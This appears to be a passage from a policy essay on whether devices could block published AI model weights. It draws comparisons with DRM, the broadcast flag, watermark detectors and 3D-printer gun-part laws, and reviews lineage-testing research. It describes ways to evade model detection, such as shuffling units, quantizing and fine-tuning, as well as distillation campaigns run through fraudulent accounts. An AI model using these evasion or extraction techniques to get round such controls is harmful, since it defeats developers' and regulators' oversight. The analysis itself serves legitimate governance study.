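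The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words), more than ten times as long as models with the other safeguards they tested. This is a real advance, and it needs no key or special chip. A person who downloads such a model has everything needed to run it, as premise (2) says, but the filtering kept the dangerous knowledge out of the file.

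A filtered model could still use dangerous information that appeared in its prompt, for example from a web search. Adding a second safeguard helped, but nothing the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with searching. Filtering also seems best suited to subjects that a developer can remove cleanly. The ability to attack computer networks would probably be harder to remove, because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming and network defense.

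### Recording a film and distilling a model

A machine has to decrypt an encrypted film or encrypted weights before using them, so a person who controls the machine may be able to extract them. A film is also vulnerable because the customer has to see it. However well the player protects the key, a camera in front of the screen can record the whole film, though perhaps at lower quality.

A model's user only needs to see its outputs, and whether these reveal the weights depends on which outputs they are. Suppose someone could feed numbers directly into a tiny layer whose weight table has the rows (3, −1) and (0.5, 2), and could see the raw results. The inputs 1 and 0 would give 3 and 0.5, the inputs 0 and 1 would give −1 and 2, and those four results are the four weights. A large model has many layers with other functions between them, and its user normally sees only the final output.

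Revealing intermediate results can expose a model's weights. The encrypted genomic system let the user's computer decrypt results partway through the calculation. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* concludes that a determined user could use ordinary statistics to work out the weights of each segment.

Final outputs still allow distillation. Cheng argues that no lock is perfect even in theory, because a person who holds the locked model and can get unlimited authorised answers can eventually reconstruct what it does. Cheng proposes limiting the number of answers.

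Copying a model's abilities from its answers can take many exchanges. A 2026 draft technical standard by Sharif describes a campaign in which three AI laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges to extract abilities from a leading model. The laboratories didn't obtain the original weights, and a student model trained on such answers may be weak on anything the questions didn't cover. In these respects, encrypted weights may be easier to guard than films, which a pirate can copy in one viewing.

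That advantage matters most to a developer who wants to protect an investment. It is less reassuring to someone worried about misuse, because a distilled model with the same dangerous ability is just as harmful, even if it counts as a different model. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* notes that a lock may stop an attacker from copying a model but not from querying it. When the model runs on a customer's own servers, the developer may not see the queries. NVIDIA's design deliberately keeps the customer's logs from the developer, so the developer could cut off a customer it distrusted but might be unable to tell which customers those should be.

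### Copies that are already readable

The developer must apply all of these locks before anyone else has a readable copy of the weights. A broker can refuse to release a decryption key, but someone with an unencrypted copy doesn't need one. A developer could scramble a public model's weights so that they work only on one kind of chip, but people could still use the original file. Filtering the training data means training a new model from scratch, which leaves the released model unchanged.

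A lock on a future model can also fail later. Clifford and colleagues mention that weights from Meta's Llama family leaked even though Meta released them only to people who accepted its terms. Encryption would have made that leak harder, but if a decrypted copy gets out, the developer is in the same position as if it had published the weights.

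## Devices told to refuse content that is not encrypted

A film copied from a disc and posted online is no longer encrypted. Any player can read it, just as any computer can read published weights. A critic could therefore object that published weights resemble the leaked copy more than the protected disc the argument compares them with, and that studios have been dealing with leaked copies for decades.

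DRM does not stop people from using a copy that has already leaked. Biddle and colleagues point out that a computer with a DRM system can still play everything its owner gets from file sharing. They list five things that file sharing needs: a way for new works to enter, a network to pass them on, devices to play them, a way to search, and storage. DRM is meant to keep new works from entering, and lawsuits mostly targeted the search services. To target the playing devices, legislators would have to make manufacturers build players that detect copied material and refuse to play it. A computer that blocked a published model would work like these players, so they are a more relevant precedent than DRM.

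A player that refused to show a leaked film would block few lawful viewers, because hardly anyone has permission to watch it. But developers publish weights for people to use, so a block aimed at attackers would also stop a hospital or laboratory that runs the same file.

Under premise (3), a block on a readable file must either recognise the file or limit what machines may run. Governments and companies have tried several times to make devices refuse or restrict material they could already read, with very different results.

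### The broadcast flag

American television stations broadcast digital programmes without encryption, so any device with an antenna and a suitable tuner can receive them. In the early 2000s, film studios threatened to keep their programmes off digital television unless the government protected those programmes from copying. The government wanted the switch to digital to succeed, partly because it planned to auction the old analogue frequencies.

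According to the Congressional Research Service's *Copyright Protection of Digital Television*, a 2007 briefing for Congress, the industry groups that worked on protecting digital broadcasts considered encrypting them at the source too expensive or technically impractical. They compromised on the broadcast flag, a short code in the signal that means "do not redistribute".

The broadcast flag doesn't change the picture or prevent any tuner from receiving it. In *The Broadcast Flag*, Seltzer (2005) compares the flag to the line "please do not forward" at the bottom of an unencrypted email. She adds that a regulator who wanted to enforce that line would have to redesign every email program, including the few lines of code a student writes for a networking class.

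The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, did something similar for television in November 2003. It required every device made on or after 1 July 2005 that could receive digital broadcasts, including tuner cards for computers, to check for the broadcast flag. When a tuner found the flag, it could pass the programme only to certain outputs, such as analogue or low-resolution ones, or to recording systems that the FCC had approved. Viewers could still watch every programme, and broadcasters could choose whether to use the flag.

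The order also contained a robustness rule, which required devices to resist "an ordinary user using generally available tools or equipment", a modest standard. Manufacturers could build a television tuner without a key, so the FCC had to use regulation to apply the pressure that the studios had put on DVD makers through a licence.

The broadcast flag was in one respect easier to enforce than a marker in a weights file would be. A broadcast enters the home through a tuner, so a compliant tuner would read the flag before the viewer could delete it. A weights file arrives over an ordinary internet connection, and its new owner can edit the header before any software loads the model. The FCC's rule was also meant to prevent leaks, and devices without tuners would have had no duty to refuse a copy that had leaked through an old tuner.

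Seltzer, who objected to the rule, had built her own high-definition recorder from a computer, a tuner card and free software. She writes that nothing she did with it infringed copyright, but that the rule would have barred anyone from making the tuner card after July 2005 because the card gave its owner the full digital signal. She argues that a requirement to resist changes by the user is "by definition incompatible with open source". DVD licences had already created the same conflict with Linux, and the rule extended it to a signal that anyone could receive.

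She also expected the rule to take lawful uses away from honest viewers without stopping dedicated pirates, who would still have older tuners, analogue outputs and experts who could build new equipment. Someone excerpting the news for a parody needs the same function as someone reselling the programme, and a device can't distinguish the two uses. Seltzer recalls that Universal had suggested a similar flag during its lawsuit over Sony's Betamax video recorder. The Supreme Court rejected it and held that recording a programme to watch later was lawful, a use that earlier rules might well have blocked.

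Seltzer worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that was suing to overturn the rule, so her essay presents one side's case. The FCC conceded that mass copying of high-definition programmes was not imminent, but predicted that it would come and that studios would move their best material to pay television if nobody acted first. Slow connections supported the view that the danger was not immediate, since even in 2007 the Congressional Research Service estimated that an hour of high-definition television could take 10 to 15 hours to download.

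Nine organisations representing libraries and consumers challenged the rule in *American Library Association v. FCC*. To show that the rule would harm them, they described a librarian at North Carolina State University who helped a professor put clips of a Spanish-language talk show online for a distance-learning course. They argued that Congress had never given the FCC power to issue the rule, that the rule conflicted with copyright law, and that the FCC had not justified it properly.

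Judge Edwards (2005), writing for a unanimous court in *Amer Library Assn, et al v. FCC, et al*, accepted the first argument. The FCC had cited no specific statute and relied on its "ancillary" jurisdiction, a general power to make rules that help it carry out its other duties. That power covers only communication by wire or radio, which includes a television set while it is receiving a broadcast. But the flag had no effect until the broadcast was complete, so the FCC was regulating what a device did with a programme it had already received, which Congress had not authorised. Edwards wrote that the rules were "ancillary to nothing" because no statutory duty lay behind them.

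The court issued its ruling in May 2005, eight weeks before the rule would have taken effect. It did not decide the other two arguments, so the ruling does not show whether the flag was a good idea or would have reduced copying. Congress could still pass the rule itself. EFF's *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, a short statement on the victory, warned that the studios would go to Congress next. Two bills in 2006 would have given the FCC the missing authority, but neither became law.

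A US agency that wanted to make chips refuse certain models would face the same question about its powers. The model would also be on the owner's machine before the block took effect, so the agency would probably need a statute that clearly covers what a device does with files it already has.

### Detectors for hidden marks

A label like the broadcast flag is stored alongside the picture and sound, so anyone with the file can remove it without changing them. A watermark is harder to remove because the publisher embeds it in the picture or sound itself, as tiny changes that people don't notice but a detector can find. A player with a detector could refuse to copy a marked film, or refuse to play it without a licence, even if the file had leaked.

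Biddle and colleagues thought that such detectors would fail, partly for a commercial reason. A computer with DRM can play everything it could play before, plus the new material that DRM unlocks. A detector only reduces what a player can play, so a player with one is worth less to its buyer than the same player without it. Biddle and colleagues concluded that manufacturers were unlikely to install detectors widely unless a law forced them to, and mentioned a bill by Senator Hollings as a step toward such a law.

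This argument applies to published weights. A graphics card that refuses to run some models is a worse product than a rival that runs them all. Manufacturers sometimes restrict what their products can do for reasons of their own, as Nvidia did when it limited cryptocurrency mining on some graphics cards, but buyers don't ask for these limits.

Their first technical objection was that simple changes to the file could remove every watermark they knew of or make it unreadable. A designer can make a mark sturdier, but the detector then has to search for it under every distortion that a pirate might have applied. Suppose somebody has slightly changed the speed of a song and cut off its opening. The detector might have to try 200 speeds and 1,000 starting points, or 200,000 combinations, and every additional type of change multiplies the total. A cheap player can't test that many combinations for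 every song.

Watermarking also brings back the need to protect a secret key. The publisher usually inserts the mark with this key, and the detector needs the same key to find it. Every player would therefore contain the key, and one person who extracted it could help everyone else remove marks. A detector in every home also lets people test whether they have removed a mark, by playing the altered file to see if the device refuses it.

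The owner of an ordinary computer can replace any software that contains a detector, including the operating system, with software that doesn't. Biddle and colleagues thought hardware detectors were little better. They expected pirates to defeat one within days, while the device's owner would expect to keep it for years and would resent paying for a replacement.

They wrote this in 2002 as a forecast, based on their knowledge of the technology rather than on a test of detectors in people's homes. Some of it is out of date because many devices now receive updates over the internet, so a manufacturer can repair a detector that pirates have beaten if the device's owner installs the update. The point about secret keys is also weaker for published weights, since a detector could compare a file with a public list and would have no key to hide. The points about altered files and replaceable software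 apply just as strongly to weights.

The music industry had already tried to build the kind of system Biddle and colleagues criticised. In the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), record labels and technology companies tried to agree on a standard for players that would screen out pirated songs by their watermarks. In September 2000 SDMI invited the public to try to remove the candidate watermarks, and researchers from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox reported that they had defeated all four. SDMI suspended its work in May 2001 because its members could not agree on a screening technology.

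Even a perfect watermark would have left a large gap, because devices had to play anything without a mark. People already owned millions of unmarked CDs, and customers would not have accepted a player that rejected those. A watermark for models would leave the same gap, because a developer could add it only to future releases.

### A detector that came with a key

Manufacturers eventually built watermark detectors into millions of players. The watermark, called Cinavia, is an inaudible signal in a film's soundtrack, with different versions for cinemas and encrypted discs. Finding the cinema version indicates that somebody recorded the film in a cinema. Finding the disc version in an unencrypted file indicates that the file is a copy. In either case, the player mutes the sound or stops the film.

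Cinavia comes close to what a block on published weights would need, because the player refuses to play an unencrypted file that it is able to play. Cinavia's watermark also survives considerable degradation, including being recorded with a microphone in a cinema, which makes it more robust than Biddle and colleagues thought likely.

They were right, however, that manufacturers would not install a detector without another incentive. Makers of Blu-ray players need keys for AACS, the encryption on the discs, and since February 2012 the AACS licence has required new players to detect Cinavia. If a company leaves out the detector, its new players can't play Blu-ray discs. Buyers accept a player that refuses some files because it also plays discs that other machines can't. An AI developer would be copying this arrangement if it offered chip makers the keys to a new model on condition that their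 chips block an old one.

The licence binds only companies that want the keys. Free media programs on ordinary computers have no detector, so a person with a marked file can play it there. Cinavia therefore makes pirated films less convenient to watch on the player under the television. This has some value to a studio, but it would do very little to stop a person who needs only one machine without a detector.

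### A law for video recorders

The US Congress has also required a class of devices, analogue video cassette recorders, to respond to a signal in unencrypted material. Section 1201 of the DMCA, the 1998 law that protected DVD encryption, generally doesn't require a consumer electronics or computer product to respond to any particular protective measure, so long as the product isn't itself a circumvention tool. Section 1201(k) makes an exception for these recorders.

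Videocassette recorders contain a circuit, the automatic gain control, that adjusts the strength of the incoming signal so that the recording is neither too bright nor too dark. Studios found that adding pulses to a part of the signal that viewers don't see made the circuit misadjust the signal and ruined the recording. The pulses didn't affect television sets, so a rented tape looked normal on the screen but produced an unwatchable copy. Most recorders in the dominant VHS format reacted this way because of how they were built, but a manufacturer could have designed one that didn't. Section 1201(k) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act barred companies from making or selling new VHS recorders that failed to respond to the pulses, starting eighteen months after the Act became law.

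The rule was narrow. It named a specific technology and a few tape formats, and it exempted professional recorders and second-hand machines. Studios could use the signal on tapes and pay-per-view films, but not to stop people from recording ordinary broadcasts. That protected what most owners had bought their machines to do, which probably explains why the rule attracted far less opposition than the broadcast flag.

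The mandate lasted until video cassettes became obsolete. It was never a strong barrier, since people could buy small devices that cleaned up the signal, but it stopped most owners from copying a rented film by connecting two recorders. Congress had an easier task because a video recorder did only one job, no one could install new software on it, and the manufacturers already knew how to comply.

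### Banknotes in copiers and image software

Banknote detection is the longest-running success. Many notes, including euro notes, carry a pattern of small rings, and colour copiers that detect the pattern refuse to make a usable copy. Some image-editing programs have a separate check. Adobe Photoshop, for example, has refused to open images of many banknotes since 2003. A group of central banks supplies the detection software to companies, which include it voluntarily.

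A banknote is an unencrypted picture, and a scanner can read it as easily as any other. But banknotes are unusually easy to detect, because central banks can design them with a pattern that machines recognise and each design stays in use for years. Removing the pattern also changes how the note looks. Few customers have a good reason to copy money at full size and in colour, so manufacturers lose almost no sales by blocking such copies.

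The detector deters people who are tempted to counterfeit money with an office machine, and the central banks don't depend on it to stop everyone. Other image editors, such as the free program GIMP, have no such check, and a professional counterfeiter may not use a copier at all. Anyone who manages to print a copy still has to reproduce the paper and the holograms, and risks prison for spending the notes. These other defences make it hard to know how many counterfeits the detector has prevented, but they also mean that a modest effect is enough.

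### Printers that refuse gun parts

In 2026 two American states passed laws on 3D printers, which build solid objects from digital designs. These laws are closer to a block on published weights than anything in film or music. Unencrypted designs for guns and gun parts are already widely available to download, and people can alter them. The legislators are concerned about physical harm rather than lost sales. *First-of-its-kind law in New York* (Lieb, 2026) reports that US authorities received about 27,500 privately made guns recovered in crimes in 2023, up from about 1,600 in 2017. The figures don't show how many of them came from 3D printers.

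Mir (2026), writing for EFF in *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder*, notes with regret that New York was the first state to act. The law, *Three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026), forbids selling or delivering a 3D printer in the state without blocking technology. A working group of experts has a year from its first meeting to recommend minimum standards. Lieb explains that the software would compare each design with a digital library of gun parts and reject it if it resembles one. The requirement would begin in 2029 or later, depending on whether the experts consider it feasible.

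California's law, signed in September, is more cautious. GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) gives the final text, under which a printer must not start any job until a detection algorithm has checked that the file would not produce a gun. But the requirement depends on ASTM International, a private organisation that writes technical standards. From July 2027, the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard that shows blocking to be feasible. If it has, the department gets up to two years to write the rules, and the ban on selling printers without the blocking begins a year after that. The department's duty to check lapses in July 2029, so a standard published just before then might not affect sales until 2032.

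The bill became much weaker in the legislature. The earlier versions summarised in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) would have banned sales of printers without the technology from a fixed date in 2029, set up a state list of approved models, and made it a crime to disable the block to make guns. The final law contains none of these provisions. Morales (2026) reports in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* that it also does not apply to existing machines. Lieb gives an industry estimate of more than 3 million printers worldwide, some costing only a few hundred dollars.

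People in the industry disagree about whether detection can work. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which sells software for comparing shapes, told Lieb that geometric search is mature and ready for this use. Stevenson predicts in a trade blog post, *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (2026), that ASTM will never publish a standard, because gun parts often have the same shapes as harmless ones. For example, a hand drill looks somewhat like a pistol, and if printers accept drills, designers will make guns that look like drills. Bill Decker, who heads a 3D printing trade association, told Lieb that his association supports the laws but that "it's not going to work".

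Chultarsky has a product to sell and Stevenson writes for people who want unrestricted printers, so neither is a neutral judge. They are also answering slightly different questions, since a program may be very good at finding copies of a known part and still fail against people who redesign the part to get past it. EFF argued in April that New York's proposal has this second problem, because design files are so easy to alter that comparing them with a library of forbidden files won't stop anyone who is trying to avoid a match.

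False alarms are a separate problem, even when the error rate is small. Suppose people print a million objects, of which 100 are gun parts, and the detector is right 99% of the time about both gun parts and harmless objects. It blocks 99 gun parts and 9,999 harmless objects, so about 99% of its refusals are mistakes. Mir gave Lieb pipes and an S-shaped wall hook as examples of harmless objects that could be mistaken for gun parts. A detector that blocks fewer objects would make fewer of these mistakes but miss more altered gun parts. Trying to recognise altered copies of a model among the many harmless models people run involves the same trade-off.

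In *3D Printer Surveillance*, the security expert Schneier calls printer blocking the same problem as DRM, because both try to stop general-purpose computers from doing specific things. His comparison holds for the machines, since a printer takes its instructions from a computer and many hobbyists install their own software on the printer. But DRM starts with an encrypted file, while a printer has to recognise a gun part in a readable design that anyone can change, so it needs a detector of the type that Biddle and colleagues criticised.

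Legislators and regulators have also differed over how hard the block should be to defeat. Fabbaloo's *Washington Bill Would Require Weapon-Blocking Software in 3D Printers* quotes a bill under which "a user with significant technical skill" must be unable to get around the block. The FCC had asked television makers to stop only an ordinary user with ordinary tools. The higher standard makes sense when a single successful bypass could produce a weapon, though the record of copy protection suggests it is very hard to meet.

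### Conditions for a refusal that holds

The detectors that lasted were in machines with few manufacturers and a limited purpose. A central bank can approach the companies that make colour copiers, and one licence covers every maker of Blu-ray players. The owner of a copier or disc player can also rarely change its software. SDMI, by contrast, needed agreement among many companies with conflicting interests, and people were already playing music on ordinary computers. The broadcast flag would have covered computers too, which is why it threatened open-source recorders.

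These devices had a short, slowly changing list of things to refuse. More importantly, the people who wanted those things refused had designed them to be recognisable. Central banks put the rings on their notes, and studios put the marks in their soundtracks and the pulses on their tapes. Designers of guns for home printing will not add a mark that helps a printer reject them. Published models fall between these cases. A developer could watermark a model before release, but people who make altered copies have no reason to keep the watermark, and the models that are already public mostly predate any such plan. A detector would have to recognise those models by their weights or behaviour.

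The successful cases also targeted casual users. The studios only needed most people to give up when a copied tape looked bad. People who want to use a public model for a cyberattack are already prepared to put in some work, and only one of them needs to find a machine or an altered file that gets past the block. The casual users of published models are mostly hobbyists and businesses that nobody wants to stop.

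These cases are consistent with premise (3), since every device either recognised a mark or a shape or ran only what somebody had approved. But the premise presents these methods as alternatives, and a denylist needs both. A detector works only while the owner can't replace it, which is why the FCC added a robustness rule to a flag that any tuner could read. A denylist for models would therefore have to recognise the forbidden weights and also restrict what software the owner may install, so it would be exposed to the objections in both premise (4) and premise (5). An allowlist would avoid the objection in premise (4), but it would require approval for everything else that people run.

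## When two weight files count as the same model

A denylist for published models has to recognise the forbidden ones. Premise (4) is that recognition fails because people can change the weights and still have a working model. Whether that is true depends on what counts as the same model. Changing one of a model's eight billion weights produces a different file, but hardly anyone would call it a different model. The answer is less clear when someone retrains a chat model to write medical notes, because this changes what the model does, but nearly everything in it still comes from the original developer.

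### Four senses of "same"

In the strictest sense, two files are the same if their bits are identical. Software checks this with a hash, a short number computed from the whole file. Good hash functions make it practically impossible for two different files to share a hash, so a list of hashes can stand in for a list of files.

Two files have an identical function if they give the same output for every input, even if their weights differ. They have common descent if their weights come from the same training run, as when two companies fine-tune the same published model. They have similar behaviour if they give much the same answers or are good at the same tasks, whatever their history.

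The table applies these four senses to things people do with published models. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by taking a weighted average.

| What someone does | Identical bits (same hash) | Identical function | Common descent | Similar behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Converts it to another format | No | Yes, apart from rounding | Yes | Yes |
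| Quantizes it | No | No, but close | Yes | Usually |
| Fine-tunes it | No | No | Yes | Depends on the new training |
| Merges it with another model | No | No | Yes, with each parent | Partly |
| Distils it into a model with fresh weights | No | No | No | Yes, on the subjects the student learned |

A hash matches only an exact copy, while a test of whether one set of weights was derived from another could in principle recognise everything except the distilled model. The relevant meaning of "same model" also depends on the person's concern, since a developer who suspects a rival of copying its model cares about where the weights came from, while someone worried about cyberattacks cares about how the model behaves.

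### Swapping two hidden units

A tiny network shows how easily a hash can change while the model stays the same. It has two inputs, two hidden units, which are intermediate values that the user never sees, and one output. Its formula is

f(x) = D relu(Gx)

where relu is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. The table G has the rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), one for each hidden unit, and D = (2, 5) sets how much each unit counts in the output.

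Suppose the input x is (1, 1). The first hidden unit is 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, and the second is 3 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 2. Both are positive, so relu leaves them unchanged. The output is 2 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 16.

Swapping the two hidden units gives G the rows (3, −1) and (1, 2) and changes D to (5, 2). The hidden units now have the values 2 and 3, and the output is 5 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 16. The two versions agree on every other input too, because they add the same two terms in the opposite order. But the new file lists its numbers in a different order, so it has a different hash.

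This is a function-preserving change, or what *Flat oceans* (2026) calls a parameter symmetry. Another example is rescaling, which *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes alongside reordering. If the first unit's row in G becomes (10, 20) and its entry in D becomes 0.2, the unit's value rises from 3 to 30, but it still contributes 0.2 × 30 = 6 to the output. This works because multiplying relu's input by ten also multiplies its output by ten. Many language models use smoother functions such as GELU, which don't have this property, but a standard layer with GELU still allows reordering, according to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025).

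Reordering alone gives a huge number of versions. A layer with h hidden units has h! (h × (h − 1) × … × 1) orderings, so two units have 2 orderings and ten units have 3,628,800. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 has 32 layers with 11,008 hidden units each. The number of orderings for one of those layers has nearly 40,000 digits, so nobody could list the hashes of all the resulting files.

A better detector could sort the hidden units into a standard order before computing the hash. That would undo any reordering, and a similar step could undo rescaling. The detector would still miss a match if even one number changed slightly, and quantization and fine-tuning change nearly all of them.

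People also change hashes without meaning to hide anything. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that looks for a model's parents. The tool has to allow for changes made by the standard program that converts models to GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses. In Llama-type models, that program rearranges some rows in the attention layers, the parts of a language model that relate words to one another. A hobbyist who converts a model to run it at home therefore ends up with a different file, even before quantizing it.

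### Proving that two networks compute the same thing

A detector could ignore the numbers in the file and compare the two networks' outputs. One input that gives different outputs proves that the networks compute different functions, but proving that they agree on every input is much harder. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that deciding whether the outputs of two relu networks always stay within a given distance of each other is coNP-complete. This means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

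Even simpler questions can be hard, such as whether a network computes anything more complicated than a single linear formula. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) shows that this is easy to decide for networks with one hidden layer but hard in general for networks with two or more.

These results describe the worst case. An expert who suspects that someone has only reordered a model's units can check that quickly. The bigger problem is that identical function is the wrong standard for a block. A quantized copy gives slightly different outputs from the original, so it would not count as the same model, but it may be just as useful to an attacker.

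### How descent shows in the weights

Common descent is a more promising criterion because training starts from random weights. Two developers who follow the same recipe on the same data will normally start from different weights, and training never fully erases the difference.

In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's random starting weights bias its predictions even before training. They gave random text to an untrained model with 1.2 billion weights and recorded which token it predicted next. The model predicted the same token up to 10% of the time, though each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary should come up very rarely. A model with different starting weights predicted a different token most often. These biases persist through training, and Li and colleagues used them to tell apart models that differed only in their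 random starting weights.

Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's finished weights, so the child inherits the parent's history. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used this fact to build a lineage test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. They count two models as unrelated if each started from its own random weights, even if both were then trained on the same data.

Their main idea uses the symmetry that defeats a hash. The order of the hidden units is arbitrary at the start of training, and ordinary training treats every position alike. Unit 1 of one model is therefore no more likely to resemble unit 1 of an unrelated model than unit 700. If one model descends from the other, units in the same position usually still resemble each other.

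For one layer, the test compares the incoming weights of every hidden unit in the first model with those of every hidden unit in the second. It then pairs the units one to one to maximize their total similarity. If the models are related, most units will be paired with the unit in the same position. A rank correlation measures how closely the pairing follows the original order and gives a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would agree at least this well by chance. The test repeats this for each layer and combines the results.

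Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the architecture of the 7-billion-weight Llama. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and the test identified all of them. The p-values were below 10⁻³⁰⁰ when they compared Llama 2 with its descendants, and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 when they compared it with four unrelated models, as expected by chance.

The related models included Llemma, a mathematics model that descends from Llama 2. Its descent was still unmistakable after training on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount Meta used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from the 70-billion-weight Llama 2.

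Comparing the models' outputs worked much worse. Meta made CodeLlama, a programming model, from Llama 2, but its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did. Anyone comparing outputs alone would have wrongly concluded that those two models were more closely related to Llama 2 than CodeLlama was.

Because this test depends on the order of the units, anyone can defeat it by shuffling them after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another test for models whose makers may be hiding where they came from. In most current language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and reordering the units means moving both sets together. The researchers run sample text through both models and pair each unit in one model with a unit in the other. They do this twice, once using the values from each set of weights. If the models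 are related, the two pairings agree even if someone has shuffled the units, and if they are unrelated, the pairings agree no more than they would by chance.

This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. Its results on the related pairs were all close to zero. The researchers also replaced layers of a fine-tuned model, one at a time, with new layers trained from scratch to imitate the old ones. The test still detected the relationship, even when applied only to the replaced layer.

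The test also works on models of different sizes. Meta made the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 by cutting down the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, and the test showed which layers of the larger model Meta had used. To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data with the same recipe but different random starts. The test found no sign that they were related.

### A signature that ignores order and scale

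*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) avoids the problem of shuffled hidden units by multiplying the table of weights leading out of those units by the table leading into them. Reordering the units doesn't change the product.

In the tiny network above, this means multiplying D by G, which gives 2 × (1, 2) + 5 × (3, −1) = (17, −1). The swap gives 5 × (3, −1) + 2 × (1, 2), which is also (17, −1). Rescaling doesn't change the result either, because 0.2 × (10, 20) + 5 × (3, −1) = (17, −1). The product leaves out relu, so it doesn't fully describe what the network computes, but it works as a label.

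In a real language model, the product is a large square table. Training tends to shift the numbers on its diagonal, from top left to bottom right, in the same direction in every model, which makes unrelated models look slightly alike. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract the diagonal's average from each number on it, and the resulting table is the layer's signature. For example, a table with the rows (−3, 1) and (2, −5) has a diagonal average of −4, so it becomes (1, 1) and (2, −1).

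The lineage score is the average similarity between the signatures of matching layers. It is 1 for identical models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. To set the threshold for a match, the researchers compare the reference model with several models they know to be unrelated. A suspect model must score higher than all of them.

The researchers tested the method on networks they had trained themselves, so they knew which ones were related. One benchmark had 52 pairs of very small networks, and the other had 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million weights each. The score separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly in both. Among the language models, the lowest-scoring descendant had 70% of its weights pruned and still scored 0.855. The highest score for an unrelated model was 0.004, and students distilled from the reference model scored about 0.002.

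Comparing weights position by position worked as well as Thakur and Khoury's score until they shuffled the models' units. In fine-tuned models from four public families, shuffling removed more than 93% of the direct comparison's signal but barely changed their score.

The final comparison was between Llama 2 and ten public models of similar design. Meta's chat version and Vicuna, a fine-tuned version from outside Meta, both scored above 0.99. CodeLlama scored only 0.336 after its long additional training. That was still hundreds of times higher than the seven independently trained models, which all scored 0.0004 or less. These results separate related from unrelated models very clearly, but the sample is small. The language-model benchmark had only eight separately trained starting models, and Llama 2 was the only public family compared with several unrelated models.

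### Pruning, quantization and merging

Other changes can make lineage harder to detect than fine-tuning does, and the same test may not work best for all of them. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared six tests, including one of their own, in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*.

Three of the tests illustrate the differences. PCS compares weights position by position. ICS compares products of weights that stay the same under reordering, much as Thakur and Khoury do. TrFP, Tang and colleagues' own test, runs sample texts through each model and records how strongly each layer changes the model's internal representation of the text. Scores near 1 indicate a close relationship, and Tang and colleagues count scores of 0.5 or higher as a match.

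| Change to the original model | PCS | ICS | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 5 million tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning on 500 billion tokens | 0.53 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Pruning from 7 to 1.3 billion weights | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Quantization (three models) | Not applicable | 0.01 to 1.00 | 0.83 to 0.92 |
| Merging (three parents) | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.95 | 0.80 to 0.81 |
| Reordering throughout (two models) | 0.04 to 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

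The two tests that compare weights fail on different changes, so an examiner would want to run several tests. In a larger comparison of 56 models from seven families, PCS missed about 8% of the related pairs and ICS missed about 6%, but neither produced a false match. TrFP made no mistakes on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs.

The remaining three tests compare the models' internal representations of text directly. They matched every related pair but also most of the unrelated ones, and one test matched all 672. Tang and colleagues explain that models trained on similar text come to represent it in similar ways. They compared seven models with no shared ancestry and, after correcting for a statistical bias, got similarities between 0.61 and 0.80. When they reset the same models to random weights, most similarities fell to between 0.31 and 0.54.

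A cut-off higher than 0.5 would have reduced the false matches in these three tests, but it would not have removed the problem for the test examined most closely. On that test, one small Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored as more similar to an older Qwen model with different weights than to its own fine-tuned version.

A test for whether two weight files are the same model may need very little information. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces each model to eight numbers that describe how the strength of certain weight tables is distributed through its layers. Pruned and quantized copies scored at least 0.91 for similarity to their originals, and no unrelated pair scored above 0.23. With only eight numbers per model, though, accidental matches would become more likely as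 the list of models grew.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples the weights, so it needs to download only 100 to 300 megabytes of a file that can be 15 gigabytes. It takes about two minutes for a 7-billion-weight model. They tested it on a 4-bit copy of a Mistral model, after undoing the rearrangement from the format conversion. The copy scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

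The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model, whose weights are usually close to a weighted average of the parents' weights. Ordinary regression fails to recover these proportions because the parents tend to be fine-tuned versions of one base model and are nearly identical, but it works once the proportions are required to add up to one. For the merged model Monarch-7B, the tool estimated proportions of 0.37, 0.35 and 0.29, while the model's author had published 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool needs a list of possible parents, and its estimates are misleading if the list leaves out the real ones.

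### Where the tests stop working

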